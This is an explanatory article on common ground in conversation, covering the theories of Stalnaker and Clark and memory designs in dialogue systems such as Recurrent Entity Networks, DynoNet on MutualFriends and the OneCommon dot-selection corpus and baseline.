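# Common ground and recurrent memory in dialogue models

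## What common ground is and what a dialogue system would have to remember

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take each other to know, believe and accept for the purposes of that conversation. "She did it" can make sense to one listener and not to another because only the first shares with the speaker some idea of who "she" is and what "it" was. Philosophers have tried to define common ground, and psychologists have observed how people build it. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to give some version of it to dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with a person or another program.

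Early dialogue systems stored their version of common ground in symbols that a programmer had defined in advance. Neural systems, which learn from recorded conversations, store it in long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking whether a list contains common ground or only something useful for the task. Testing this requires first identifying what a system would have to remember.

### Stalnaker: propositions that everyone accepts

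Two people can have the same information without having it in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men now know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one message to both, her visit would have been common ground between them.

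The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took the phrase from Paul Grice's 1967 lectures and built a theory on it in the 1970s. In the simplest version, common ground is the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that fit what the participants have settled so far. An assertion that nobody disputes removes worlds from the set. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same set could describe Fred and Barney in both of Betty's scenarios, because it leaves out what each man believes about the other.

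In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group when every member accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, every member believes that all accept it, every member believes that all believe this, and so on without end. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason, most commonly because one believes it. Suppose Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he can see whom she means and the drink is beside the point, so he doesn't correct her. It becomes common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it, and Alice has still told him something true about the right man.

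Each participant has only an estimate of the common ground. Stalnaker calls that estimate the speaker's presuppositions, and he calls a context defective when the participants' estimates differ. Some defects are easy to fix, as when Alice asks "how old is he?" about Bob's baby daughter. A defect is harder to fix when Alice gestures towards a group and says "she is the senior senator from California", but something blocks Bob's view. He knows that Alice takes somebody to be obvious to both of them, but he cannot share that assumption because he cannot tell which woman she means. Participants face this problem under partial observability, where each sees only part of the scene and does not know which part the other sees.

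In 1979, David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard. The conversational score includes what the participants presuppose, how precise they are being, and which things are under discussion. What someone may properly say depends on the score, and whatever they say changes it. Engineers found this image easy to use because a score with rules for updating it is close to a data structure. Unlike baseball, conversation also allows what Lewis called accommodation. If a remark needs a presupposition that is not yet part of the score, the presupposition is added, within limits. When Alice says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob doesn't object that nobody had mentioned a sister.

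### Clark: understanding that two people establish together

A scoreboard shows the state of play, but somebody has to see to it that both sides read the same score. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how people do that. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, and they call the process of adding to it grounding. (Computer scientists often use the same word for linking words to perceived objects. That is a different matter, and "resolving a reference" is the clearer name for it.)

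On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it. In Clark and Brennan's example from a corpus of recorded English talk, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Alan uttered the question at the start, but he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara showed that she had caught its last words. A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice without hearing properly, may hear without understanding, or may understand. The two people continue until they both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this standard the grounding criterion, and it is looser for gossip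 than for a telephone number.

Stalnaker and Clark agree that common ground consists of attitudes about each other's attitudes, but they differ over how something becomes part of it. For Stalnaker, a remark is normally a manifest event, like a power cut in a room with two people, who each notice it and notice that the other has noticed. Clark and Brennan count his earlier work among the theories in which speakers assume that a partner has understood unless there is some sign of trouble. They argue that people look for positive signs of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a reply that fits the question, or a steady gaze. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since Stalnaker was idealising on purpose and also discusses repair at some length. It still affects how a dialogue system is built, because a program based on Stalnaker's simple model adds whatever it hears to the common ground,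 while one based on Clark's has to wait for evidence of understanding.

Stalnaker and Clark also use "accept" differently. Stalnaker's participants accept a claim by treating it as true, while Clark's accept a presentation by showing that they have understood it, and may still reject the claim. Barbara accepted Alan's question in Clark's sense and answered no. A single "okay" can express either kind of acceptance or both.

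Much of this work builds on an experiment reported in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Eight pairs of students took part, with an opaque screen between the two students in each pair. Both students had the same twelve tangram figures, abstract black shapes with no agreed names. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". Such a series of expressions for one object is called a reference chain.

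Matchers helped shape these descriptions. When one director called a figure the rabbit, the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. The director named a figure and the matcher accepted it without further discussion in 18% of exchanges on the first trial and 84% on the last.

Within a trial, directors shortened their descriptions as fewer figures remained to confuse them with, and the twelfth hardly needed describing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that this decline was 4.6 words per position on the first trial but 0.4 on the last, when the pairs had settled on their descriptions and had little left to trim. Elimination alone can't explain the difference, because it works the same way on every trial and should make the decline equally steep each time. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark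 (1992), once the partners accept that the listener has understood, that understanding joins their common ground, and the speaker designs the next reference with it in mind.

Not everyone agrees that people rely on a memory of an agreement when they use a short description. In 2002 Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar had listeners settle on descriptions with one speaker, then brought in a new speaker who used the same ones. If listeners had linked each description to the partner they agreed on it with, they should have been slower to understand the new speaker, but they were about as quick as before. So a listener may remember that "the ice skater" refers to a certain figure without remembering who accepted the description. That memory would be enough to shorten the conversation, but it would not be common ground in either Stalnaker's sense or Clark's. The same doubt applies to every machine that gets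 better at a game by remembering its earlier moves.

### Three dots and four records

An invented exchange helps separate the things a participant might remember. Ann and Ben each look at the same sheet of dots through a round window. Their windows partly overlap, but neither can see the other's. They win if they choose the same dot. Partners in the game OneCommon also have partly overlapping views of one scene.

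Ann sees a large black dot with two small grey dots beneath it, one to the left and one to the right. She tells Ben that she has three dots in a triangle with a big black one on top. Ben answers that he has the black one and a grey one below it on the left, but nothing on the right. Ann suggests taking the black one, and Ben says "okay".

| Record | What it holds | Ann's entries at the end |
|---|---|---|
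| What was said | The words, in order, with the speaker of each turn | Four turns, from her "three dots" to Ben's "okay" |
| Which object was meant | For each expression, the referent: the object or set of objects it picks out in the rememberer's own view | "A big black one" and "the black one": the top dot. Ben's "a grey one": the lower-left dot |
| What the partner can probably see | For each object in view, mentioned or not, how likely it is that the partner sees it too | Top dot: almost certain. Lower left: very likely. Lower right: unlikely |
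| What was accepted | For each claim or proposal, its grounding status: accepted, ignored, revised or limited in scope | Taking the black dot: accepted. The triangle: Ben confirmed two of its three dots |

These records are distinct because one can be wrong or missing while the others are correct. If Ben had a second big black dot, outside Ann's window, that also had a grey one below it on the left, he might choose a different dot from Ann's even though their transcripts matched word for word, "okay" included. If Ann had a fourth dot at the edge of her window that neither of them had mentioned, it would have no place among the words, the referents or the agreements, but she would still need some idea of whether Ben could see it before she brought it up. If Ben said "maybe" instead of "okay", Ann's referents and her estimate of his view would stay the same, but her proposal would not yet be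 accepted.

*Referring to the recently seen* (Kelleher and Dobnik, 2019) draws part of this distinction. It separates the discourse context, a record of what speakers have already mentioned, from the mutual knowledge set, which holds things they could mention because both know about or perceive them. In this scheme, an object enters the discourse context when a listener first resolves a reference to it. Neither Ann nor Ben can directly observe what the other perceives, so their mutual knowledge set is uncertain and the third record has to contain probabilities.

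All four are records that one person keeps privately. Common ground exists to the extent that Ann's records agree with Ben's and each has good reason to think they do. Players can also win without keeping all four. Two players who always chose the most conspicuous dot, such as a big black one, would win many rounds with no memory at all.

### Records in systems before neural networks

David Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, set out to build the fourth record into a program and ran into a difficulty with Clark's two phases. Suppose one speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and the other says "ok". The first remark is then half of a presentation. If the partner had said "ok" after each instruction, the same remark would have been a complete presentation. A program processing the first remark cannot determine which it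 is, because that depends on what comes next.

Traum's solution was to label each utterance, as it arrives, with one of seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. Each act moves a unit of content from one state to another according to a fixed table. *Conversational Grounding* (2024), which applies such labels to recorded dialogues, gives an example from a spot-the-difference game. One player reports seeing only one stone (initiate), and under Traum's table the unit then awaits an acknowledgement. The other player asks "Only one?" (request repair), so the unit awaits a repair. The first player says "yes one big stone" (repair), and the unit awaits an acknowledgement again. When the second player says "Okay yeah" (acknowledge), the unit counts as grounded. This label is provisional, because a later repair can reopen the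 unit.

Traum's model does record grounding, but only coarsely. It treats content as either grounded or not, which he concedes is an oversimplification. He uses "acknowledge" to mean that content has been understood, not that it has been agreed to, and he avoided the word "acceptance" because it might confuse the two. He also notes that there are proofs that no number of acknowledgements over a noisy channel can guarantee perfect mutual belief.

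Other designers wanted to keep a fuller record of the conversation. Larsson and Traum, in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit*, describe a program's information state as a record with a private and a shared part. In their example, the private part contains the system's beliefs and an agenda of things to do, and the shared part contains the beliefs it assumes both parties hold, the questions under discussion and the latest move. Before a travel system asks "Where do you want to go?", that question is on its agenda. Once the system has asked it, an update rule moves the question from the agenda to the stack of questions under discussion. When the user says "Malvern", another rule checks that this answers the question on top of the stack, removes the question and adds the answer to the shared beliefs. Designers can inspect every step, but in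 this small example the answer becomes shared as soon as it fits the question, with no check that the system heard it correctly. This is closer to Stalnaker's example of the lights going out than to the example of Alan and Barbara.

Most practical systems kept less. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the standard design back to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977. Its memory is a frame, a form with slots such as destination or date, and each slot takes one of a set of possible values. A completed form usually holds enough information to book a flight. It cannot record the wording, what the customer can see, or a value that the customer understood but did not agree to.

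Tracking objects in view required another kind of memory. Kelleher and Dobnik describe LIVE, a system that let a user move around a virtual town and give instructions about its buildings and trees. For every frame of the display, 28 times a second, LIVE listed the visible objects by type and colour and ranked them by how much they stood out. It kept the latest 3,000 lists, covering just under two minutes, so it could resolve a reference to a house that had just gone off the screen. It then copied the relevant list, with the chosen house marked, into a separate memory of the discourse. This gave LIVE a good record of referents, but it had difficulty with expressions that picked out two things that had never appeared in the same frame. It also avoided Ann and Ben's problem because it worked from the same display the user was looking at.

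Slots failed on open conversation because a designer has to define them in advance. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016) calls slot-filling reliable but "inherently hard to scale to new domains", since no designer can list everything users might bring up. A designer might provide slots for the size, colour and position of each dot, but these would not fit Ann's triangle, which is a relation among three dots, or Ben's "nothing on the right", which describes his window. No designer could have anticipated "the ice skater", because it was not a name for that figure until two people made it one.

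The alternative was to train one network on past dialogues and let it form its own memory. In *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Wu (2019) contrasts modular systems with these end-to-end ones, which learn a hidden representation of the dialogue. Wu names long conversations as one of their main difficulties. Designers no longer had to foresee what people would talk about, but they could no longer read the system's memory.

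### Recurrent states, attention and context windows

A recurrent network reads a conversation one word at a time and keeps a vector, the recurrent state, that summarises everything so far. If the network computed an entirely new vector at each word, traces of the early words would soon fade. A gate slows that loss. For each number *h* in the old state, the network uses the incoming word and the old state to compute a candidate replacement *c* and a gate value *z* between 0 and 1. The new number is (1 − *z*) × *h* + *z* × *c*. If *h* is 0.8, *c* is −0.4 and *z* is 0.25, the result is 0.5; if *z* is 0, the old number is unchanged. Training adjusts the weights that produce *z*, so the network learns when to overwrite old numbers. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses this method, and the older long short-term memory (LSTM) uses a similar one with an extra stored vector. The state stays the same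 size however long the conversation runs, and no part of it is labelled "black dot" or "agreed".

Attention draws on many stored vectors at once, for example one for each earlier word or one for each dot. The network computes a query vector from what it is currently processing and scores each stored item by comparing the query with that item's key vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the weighted average of the items' value vectors. Because the network blends the items instead of picking one, a slight change in a score slightly changes the output, which training needs in order to improve the scores. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) notes that soft selection from memory likewise makes memory networks, a design from 2014 and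 2015 that many dialogue systems adopted, trainable from end to end.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no recurrent state and applies attention repeatedly. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. In every layer of a language model, each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The model has access to the exact words of everything in the window, even something said an hour ago. Earlier text that no longer fits has no effect unless someone puts it back, perhaps as a summary. As long as the whole conversation fits, the window contains all of Ann's first record. It has no separate entries for the other three, so the model has to work out from the words which dot she meant, what Ben can see and what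 the two of them agreed.

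## The first recurrent memories with one slot per entity, 2016 to 2017

A recurrent state stores a whole conversation in one vector, so a remark about one person can degrade the stored information about another. In 2016 researchers at Facebook and New York University tried giving each person, place or object in a story its own vector. A Stanford group applied the idea to conversation the following year. Their system, DynoNet, plays a game in which two players search for a mutual friend, and it keeps track of what each player has mentioned in its memory.

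### Recurrent Entity Networks

Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, describe a network that reads a short story sentence by sentence and then answers questions about it. Its memory consists of roughly 5 to 20 slots. Every slot has a key, which is a vector that stays the same during reading and can stand for an entity such as Mary, and a content vector that changes. After each sentence, the network computes a gate for every slot:

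*g* = σ(*s* · *h* + *s* · *w*)

Here *s* is a vector for the sentence, *h* is the slot's content and *w* is its key. Multiplying two vectors this way gives a large number when they point in similar directions, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gate therefore opens when the sentence matches the slot's key or its current content. The network computes new content, multiplies it by *g*, adds it to the old content and rescales the sum to a length of 1. Because the length is fixed, adding new content shrinks the old content's share, so old information gradually fades.

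If a story begins "Mary picked up the ball" and continues "Mary went to the garden", the first sentence should open the gates of the slots for Mary and the ball, because it matches both slots' keys. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, and no slot reads another directly. But the ball's slot now contains a trace of Mary, so the sentence matches its content, and its gate can open and let in the ball's new location.

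Henaff and colleagues tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. With 10,000 training examples it solved all 20, with an average error of 0.5%, although they ran each task ten times and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. With 1,000 examples it failed 15 of the 20.

Henaff and colleagues also looked inside the memory after one story, using a version in which each key was tied to its own word. The slots for people and movable objects held the right locations. The milk's slot, for instance, was closest to the word "garden", where Mary had dropped it. The slots for the rooms held nothing useful, and they suggest that this was because no training question asked who was in a room. This is an early sign of a problem for anyone who hopes to find common ground in a trained memory, because a network with a slot for each entity may still not learn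 to store facts that its training questions don't require.

### A game about a mutual friend

A bAbI story has one narrator, and everything in it is true. In a conversation it matters who said something, and the listener often can't check whether it's true. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a game called MutualFriends. Each of two players has a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with three or four attributes for each friend, such as name, school, employer, hobby, or whether the friend prefers mornings or afternoons. Exactly one friend is on both lists. The players chat by typing and win if both select that friend.

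He et al. recruited pairs of online workers and collected 11,157 dialogues, about 9,000 of them successful. The average game lasted a minute and a half and took 11 messages of about five words each. Players had five minutes per game and could guess again after a wrong selection, but had to wait ten seconds between guesses.

Much of what the players typed would not fit into the slots of a travel-booking frame. They wrote that a friend "might be kelly", or that they had about equal numbers of indoor and outdoor friends. In one game, a player said that most of their friends worked for Google, and the other player asked, "do you have anyone who went to columbia?" He and colleagues point out that the question also suggests that the person asking has friends from Columbia, and that they probably work at Google. A system that treats the question only as a request for information misses these implications.

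In *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context*, Udagawa (2019) argues that MutualFriends demands only limited grounding, because its attributes come in fixed categories. "Google" means the same company on both lists, whereas two people looking at different sets of dots may disagree about which dot is "dark". Partial observability still makes the game hard. Neither player sees the other's list, so each has to keep track of what the other has claimed, asked about and ruled out.

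### How DynoNet updates its memory

DynoNet stores one player's list as a graph, a network of nodes joined by labelled links. There is a node for each friend, each attribute, and each value, such as Columbia or Google. He and colleagues call these values entities. If Jessica and Josh both went to Columbia, their nodes both link to the Columbia node. When the partner mentions a company that isn't on DynoNet's own list, DynoNet adds a node for it.

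Suppose the partner types "anyone went to columbia?" A hand-written matching program first finds the words that name entities, allowing for abbreviations and misspellings. An LSTM then encodes the message as a vector, *u*. The LSTM also carries its recurrent state from one message to the next, so DynoNet has an ordinary memory of the conversation alongside the graph.

Next, DynoNet updates the mention vector of each entity node. This vector, *M*, is the part of the memory that lasts from turn to turn:

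*M*ₜ(*v*) = *λ* *M*ₜ₋₁(*v*) + (1 − *λ*) *u*ₜ

For each entity *v* that the message mentions, the network computes a gate *λ* between 0 and 1 from the old mention vector and the new message. The gate is the share of the old value that the network keeps, like 1 − *z* in the gated recurrent unit. For every other entity, *λ* is exactly 1. If one number in the Columbia node's vector is 0.5, the message's value is 1 and *λ* is 0.6, the new value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the Google node also held 0.5, it stays at 0.5 because the message doesn't mention Google. DynoNet preserves this old information by rule, whereas an ordinary recurrent network would have to learn to do so.

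The *u* in the formula has two halves, one for DynoNet's own messages and one for the partner's. When the partner speaks, the message goes into the partner's half and DynoNet's half receives zeros. This lets the memory distinguish "I mentioned Columbia" from "my partner mentioned Columbia". Because of the zeros, each mention by one player also weakens the trace of the other player's earlier mentions of the same thing. For example, if DynoNet's half of the Columbia vector also held 0.5, and the same *λ* applies to it, the partner's question reduces that number to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

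When a message names no entity, DynoNet applies it to the entities in the previous message. If one player asks about Google friends and the other replies "No", DynoNet adds the "No" to the Google node.

The nodes then exchange information in a step called message passing. Each node receives a vector from each of its neighbours, computed from the neighbour's vector and the type of link between them. When several vectors arrive, the node takes the largest value at each position. DynoNet does this twice. In the first round, the question about Columbia reaches the friend nodes for Jessica and Josh. In the second, it reaches their other attributes, including the names "Jessica" and "Josh" and their employer, Google, all of which DynoNet might sensibly mention next. The slots in a Recurrent Entity Network had no links between them. Message passing starts from the stored mention vectors each turn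 and does not change them, so the reply can take Google's connection with Columbia into account while Google's mention vector stays the same.

A second LSTM writes the reply one word at a time, applying attention to the nodes before each word. The model also weighs the nodes' attention scores against the scores for ordinary vocabulary words, so the next word may be "have" or a name copied from a node. DynoNet represents an entity by its type and current node vector, ignoring its spelling, so it can talk about companies and schools that never appeared in training. It treats selecting a friend as another kind of message.

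He and colleagues trained DynoNet to predict what people had typed in successful games. They didn't reward it for winning or for keeping an accurate record of what its partner had said.

### What the memory added

To measure how much the changing graph helped, He and colleagues built a second system, StanoNet, whose graph stays as it was before the first message. StanoNet can still look up its own list, but its only memory of the conversation is the LSTM's recurrent state. They also wrote a rule-based system that gives every entity and every friend on its list a weight, raises or lowers the weights according to what the partner mentions or denies, and fills in sentence templates.

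Each of the three systems played with a copy of itself, a setup called self-play. For the games with people, He and colleagues generated 200 new scenarios, each with its own two lists of friends, and had online workers play every scenario at least once with each system and at least once with another person. The workers didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program, and they rated the partner from 1 to 5 afterwards.

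| Player | Success in self-play | Success with a person | Cooperation, as rated by the partner | Entities mentioned per self-play game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynoNet | 0.96 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| StanoNet | 0.78 | 0.76 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Rule-based system | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Human (two people playing together) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

DynoNet succeeded more often than StanoNet, by 18 percentage points in self-play and 11 with people. Its partners also found it more cooperative.

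Most of the human failures in the first column happened because a worker left the chat early, which programs don't do, so the column doesn't show that DynoNet plays better than people. DynoNet also seems to have guessed more than people did. He and colleagues report successes per game and per selection, and dividing the first by the second implies about 3.8 selections in a game between two DynoNets, 4.3 between two StanoNets and 2.2 between two people. A win takes at least two selections, one from each player, so people usually knew the answer before they chose, while DynoNet often did not.

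The rule-based system is a more serious problem for treating success as evidence of a good memory. With people, it won as often as DynoNet, using only a table of weights. It did this by volunteering a lot of information, mentioning almost twice as many entities per game in self-play. Partners mainly complained that it wasn't "listening" or "understanding", and they rated it significantly less cooperative than DynoNet. The win rate in this game is therefore weak evidence of how well a system follows its partner, and the partners' ratings are better evidence.

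The advantage in cooperation rests on the impressions of the people who played. When He and colleagues asked outsiders to read the finished conversations alongside the system's list, the outsiders gave DynoNet and the rule-based system the same score for cooperation, 3.9, and StanoNet 3.8. Based on the written comments, He and colleagues think the outsiders paid more attention to style than to strategy. That seems plausible, since someone who has just been ignored is well placed to notice it.

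### Did the mention vectors make the difference?

A system with a memory for each entity can outperform one without, even if the memory doesn't contribute to the improvement. In *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) adapted the Recurrent Entity Network to identify which character a word such as "you" or "she" referred to in scripts of the television series *Friends*. It was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a plain LSTM, and did much better than the LSTM on minor characters. When they switched off the updates to its memory during testing, its score did not drop.

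The improvement had come from other parts of the design. For example, the network used the same vector for a character whether that character was speaking or being mentioned, which made it easy to learn that "I" refers to the speaker. Aina and colleagues suggest that the LSTM that processed the dialogue may have stored all the necessary information, leaving the slots with nothing to add.

DynoNet contains an LSTM of the same kind, so the same could have happened there, but the comparison with StanoNet is evidence that it did not. StanoNet had the LSTM and the list but no changing graph, and it won fewer games and predicted human messages less accurately. In one game, StanoNet wrote that it had one friend who liked mornings. Its partner answered that all of theirs did, so that friend had to be the one they shared, but StanoNet moved on to a friend who preferred afternoons. He et al. think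 this happened because the partner's remark never reached the "morning" node.

But DynoNet's changing graph differs from StanoNet's fixed one in more than its mention vectors. StanoNet has no nodes for the schools and companies that only its partner has mentioned, so it can't copy their names into a reply. It also has far less memory. The LSTM has 100 units, while each of DynoNet's mention vectors holds 200 numbers, 100 per player. In the game just described, the list of nine friends contained 16 different values, so DynoNet had another 3,200 numbers to store the conversation in. Testing a StanoNet with a much larger recurrent state would help show whether DynoNet benefited from sorting its memory by entity or simply from having more memory.

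He and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. They measured loss, which is lower when a system gives a higher probability to the messages people actually typed. The loss was 2.16 with two rounds of message passing, 2.20 with one and 2.26 with none, so passing information between related entities helped to predict what people would say next. But loss doesn't measure how many games this helped to win. The ablations also didn't test the separate halves for the two players, the part of the design most relevant to common ground.

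### DynoNet and the four records

DynoNet keeps a partial record of what was said. A mention vector blends the messages that concerned one entity, usually giving recent messages more weight, and its two halves show whose messages they were. The vector doesn't preserve the exact words, but it keeps distinctions that a list of slots and values would leave out. For example, "I have two from columbia" and "anyone went to columbia?" leave different traces in the same node.

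DynoNet records which object was meant less fully than the phrase "one slot per entity" suggests, because it updates the mention vectors of values and never those of friends. If two people on its list are called Frank, a remark about one of them updates the single node for the name "Frank", and message passing carries the update to both friends. The players are searching for a friend, but the memory keeps no lasting record of which friend they are discussing. Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021) took inspiration from DynoNet in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* and gave each visible object its own vector.

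DynoNet has no explicit estimate of the partner's list. The partner's half of the Columbia vector may contain clues about whether the partner has a friend from Columbia, but it doesn't contain a probability. If nobody has mentioned a school, the partner's half of that school's vector contains nothing from the conversation. By comparison, Ann could judge that Ben probably saw a certain dot that neither of them had mentioned yet. Later systems for MutualFriends, including those in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), add explicit estimates of the partner's beliefs to language models.

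There is no record of what was accepted, and one of DynoNet's games shows why that matters. DynoNet's list had only one friend who preferred mornings, a Kathleen who worked for TRT Holdings and liked being indoors. When its human partner wrote that all their friends preferred mornings, DynoNet replied "1 of my morning likes the outdoors", which was false. The partner's only outdoor friend was also called Kathleen, but she worked for a different company and wasn't the mutual friend, so anyone who believed DynoNet would have had good reason to choose the wrong person. DynoNet then asked about TRT Holdings, the partner asked "Kathleen?", and both selected the right Kathleen.

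The game counts as a success, even though neither player had withdrawn or corrected the false claim and the partner could not check it. If DynoNet had kept a record of its own assertions and their grounding status, it could at least have compared them with its list and repaired the mistake. Its mention vectors for "morning" and "outdoor" would show only that it had mentioned them.

The same gap affects true statements. After another game, a partner complained that they had told DynoNet twice that they only had indoor friends and that it had ignored them. Each mention of "indoor" updates the node for that value, but nothing in the memory marks the question as settled.

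## OneCommon, a game in which partners see different parts of one scene, 2019 to 2021

In OneCommon, a game that Udagawa introduced in 2019, two players look at one field of grey dots through round windows whose centres lie slightly apart. Each window shows seven dots. Four, five or six of these also appear in the other window, but neither player knows which ones. Unlike players of MutualFriends, they have no names of companies or schools to rely on. The players take turns typing messages, and then each gets one chance to select a dot. They win only if both select the same one.

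Each dot has a size, a shade and two coordinates. The game draws these values at random from continuous ranges, so the players have no fixed list of colours or places to name. Udagawa hired pairs of online workers and kept 6,760 of their dialogues. The workers had six minutes per game and could not select a dot in the first minute, a rule meant to discourage guessing. They also received individual coaching. Fried and colleagues point out that this makes them better players than most online workers. A typical game took about five messages of twelve words each, more than twice as long as those in MutualFriends. Pairs won 66% of the games with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six.

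### Why the players misunderstand each other

Players often call the darkest dot they can see "black", even if it is dark grey. This works when the same dot is darkest in both windows. If the players share four dots, their windows contain ten different dots in all, and the chance that the darkest is a shared one is 4 in 10. The chance rises to 5 in 9 with five shared dots and 6 in 8 with six. If the darkest dot is not shared, only one player can see it, and "the black one" refers to different dots in the two views. The players can then choose different dots even when both describe their views honestly.

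Shapes cause similar trouble because seven dots form 35 groups of three, and almost any three dots make some kind of triangle. A player who mentions "a triangle" usually means the group that looks most like a typical one, but if one of its corners lies outside the partner's window, the partner may choose another group. Players hedge a great deal as a result. Udagawa counted 9.4 expressions such as "slightly" and "a bit" per 100 messages, compared with 0.01 in MutualFriends. The rate for expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "might" was 5.8, compared with 0.6.

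Players have to test whether they are talking about the same dot, because each sees only part of the field and the dots have no names, only continuous properties such as darkness. If both players could see the whole field, one could write "select the darkest dot" and they would win. If the dots had names, the players could compare lists even with partial views.

In one game from the corpus, the first player describes three dots in a line rising to the right, with the largest and darkest in the middle. The partner doesn't see them and instead describes a large medium-grey dot under a smaller, darker one. The first player sees a possible match but checks before agreeing, asking, "Is the larger dot slightly to the left". The partner answers "yes, slightly" and proposes the larger dot, and both select it. The failed description is still useful because it suggests that the partner can't see at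 least one of the three dots. *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (2023) describes a later system that keeps explicit estimates of which dots its partner can see.

Players also had some help besides language, because they tended to prefer the same kinds of dots. They chose darker dots over lighter ones by 63% to 37%, and favoured dots with an extreme size or shade. Udagawa trained a small network to predict, from a player's view alone, which dot the player had selected. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Adding the dialogue raised its accuracy only to 43%, while people given the same view and dialogue reached 82.5%. Part of any system's score on this task may therefore come from predicting which dots people tend to prefer.

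### What each expression picked out

A transcript and two final selections don't show which dots the players meant during the dialogue. To find out, Udagawa and Aizawa (2020) marked 40,172 referring expressions in the 5,191 successful dialogues, as described in *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*. Each expression was a short noun phrase such as "a large black dot", excluding any phrase after it such as "to the left of it".

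Online workers then looked at the speaker's view and ticked the dots each expression referred to. They could also mark an expression as ambiguous or impossible to identify. At least three workers judged each of 34,341 expressions, making 103,894 judgements in all. A program could fill in the remaining 5,831, which were easier cases such as "none of them", or an "it" whose referent was clear from earlier in the same message.

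When two workers judged the same expression, they agreed on 96.3% of the individual dots and chose exactly the same set 86.9% of the time. Exact agreement was 90% when a worker had ticked one dot, and 82% to 83% for two or three. Workers tended to disagree more often when an expression contained words such as "line", "triangle" and "few". Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what people typed, so a system can't be expected to reach 100%.

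The annotation reveals misunderstandings that are hard to spot in a transcript. In one game, a player describes three smaller circles almost in a line, and the partner replies, "I think I see it," but is referring to different dots.

This annotation supplies the second of the four records that Ann might keep: which object each expression meant. It records only what the speaker meant, so if a listener misunderstands and says nothing more about the object, the annotation doesn't show the misunderstanding. The workers were onlookers, and no player confirmed their answers. The annotation doesn't label what the partner could probably see or what the two players had accepted.

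### A baseline with one recurrent state

Udagawa and Aizawa used the annotated dialogues to train a baseline, a simple system for others to improve on. A gated recurrent unit reads the conversation word by word and stores it in one recurrent state. A separate part of the network represents each visible dot as a vector. Half of the vector describes the dot's size, shade and position, and the other half sums up how the dot differs from the other six.

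An attention module compares the recurrent state with each dot's vector and gives the dot a score. Three output modules use these scores:

- The selection module reads the state at the end of the dialogue and turns the seven scores into probabilities of being the player's final choice.
- The reference module reads the state around one expression, such as "three black dots", and decides separately for each dot whether the expression includes it.
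- The writing module reads the current state, blends the dots' vectors according to their scores, and predicts the next word.

The dots' vectors stay the same throughout the conversation. Like StanoNet in the mutual-friend game, the baseline can access its own view at any time, but its only memory of the conversation is the recurrent state.

The complete baseline predicted the player's final choice 69.1% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Training it to resolve references improved these predictions only a little, since a version without the reference module scored 67.0%, but it helped more in self-play.

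The table compares those results with a rule under which each player picks the darkest dot in view without talking. The rule's success rate is the chance, worked out above, that the same dot is darkest in both windows.

| Players | Four shared dots | Five shared dots | Six shared dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two silent players choosing their darkest dots | 40% | 56% | 75% |
| Baseline without the reference module | 42.1% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
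| Complete baseline | 45.8% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Two people | 65.8% | 77.0% | 87.0% |

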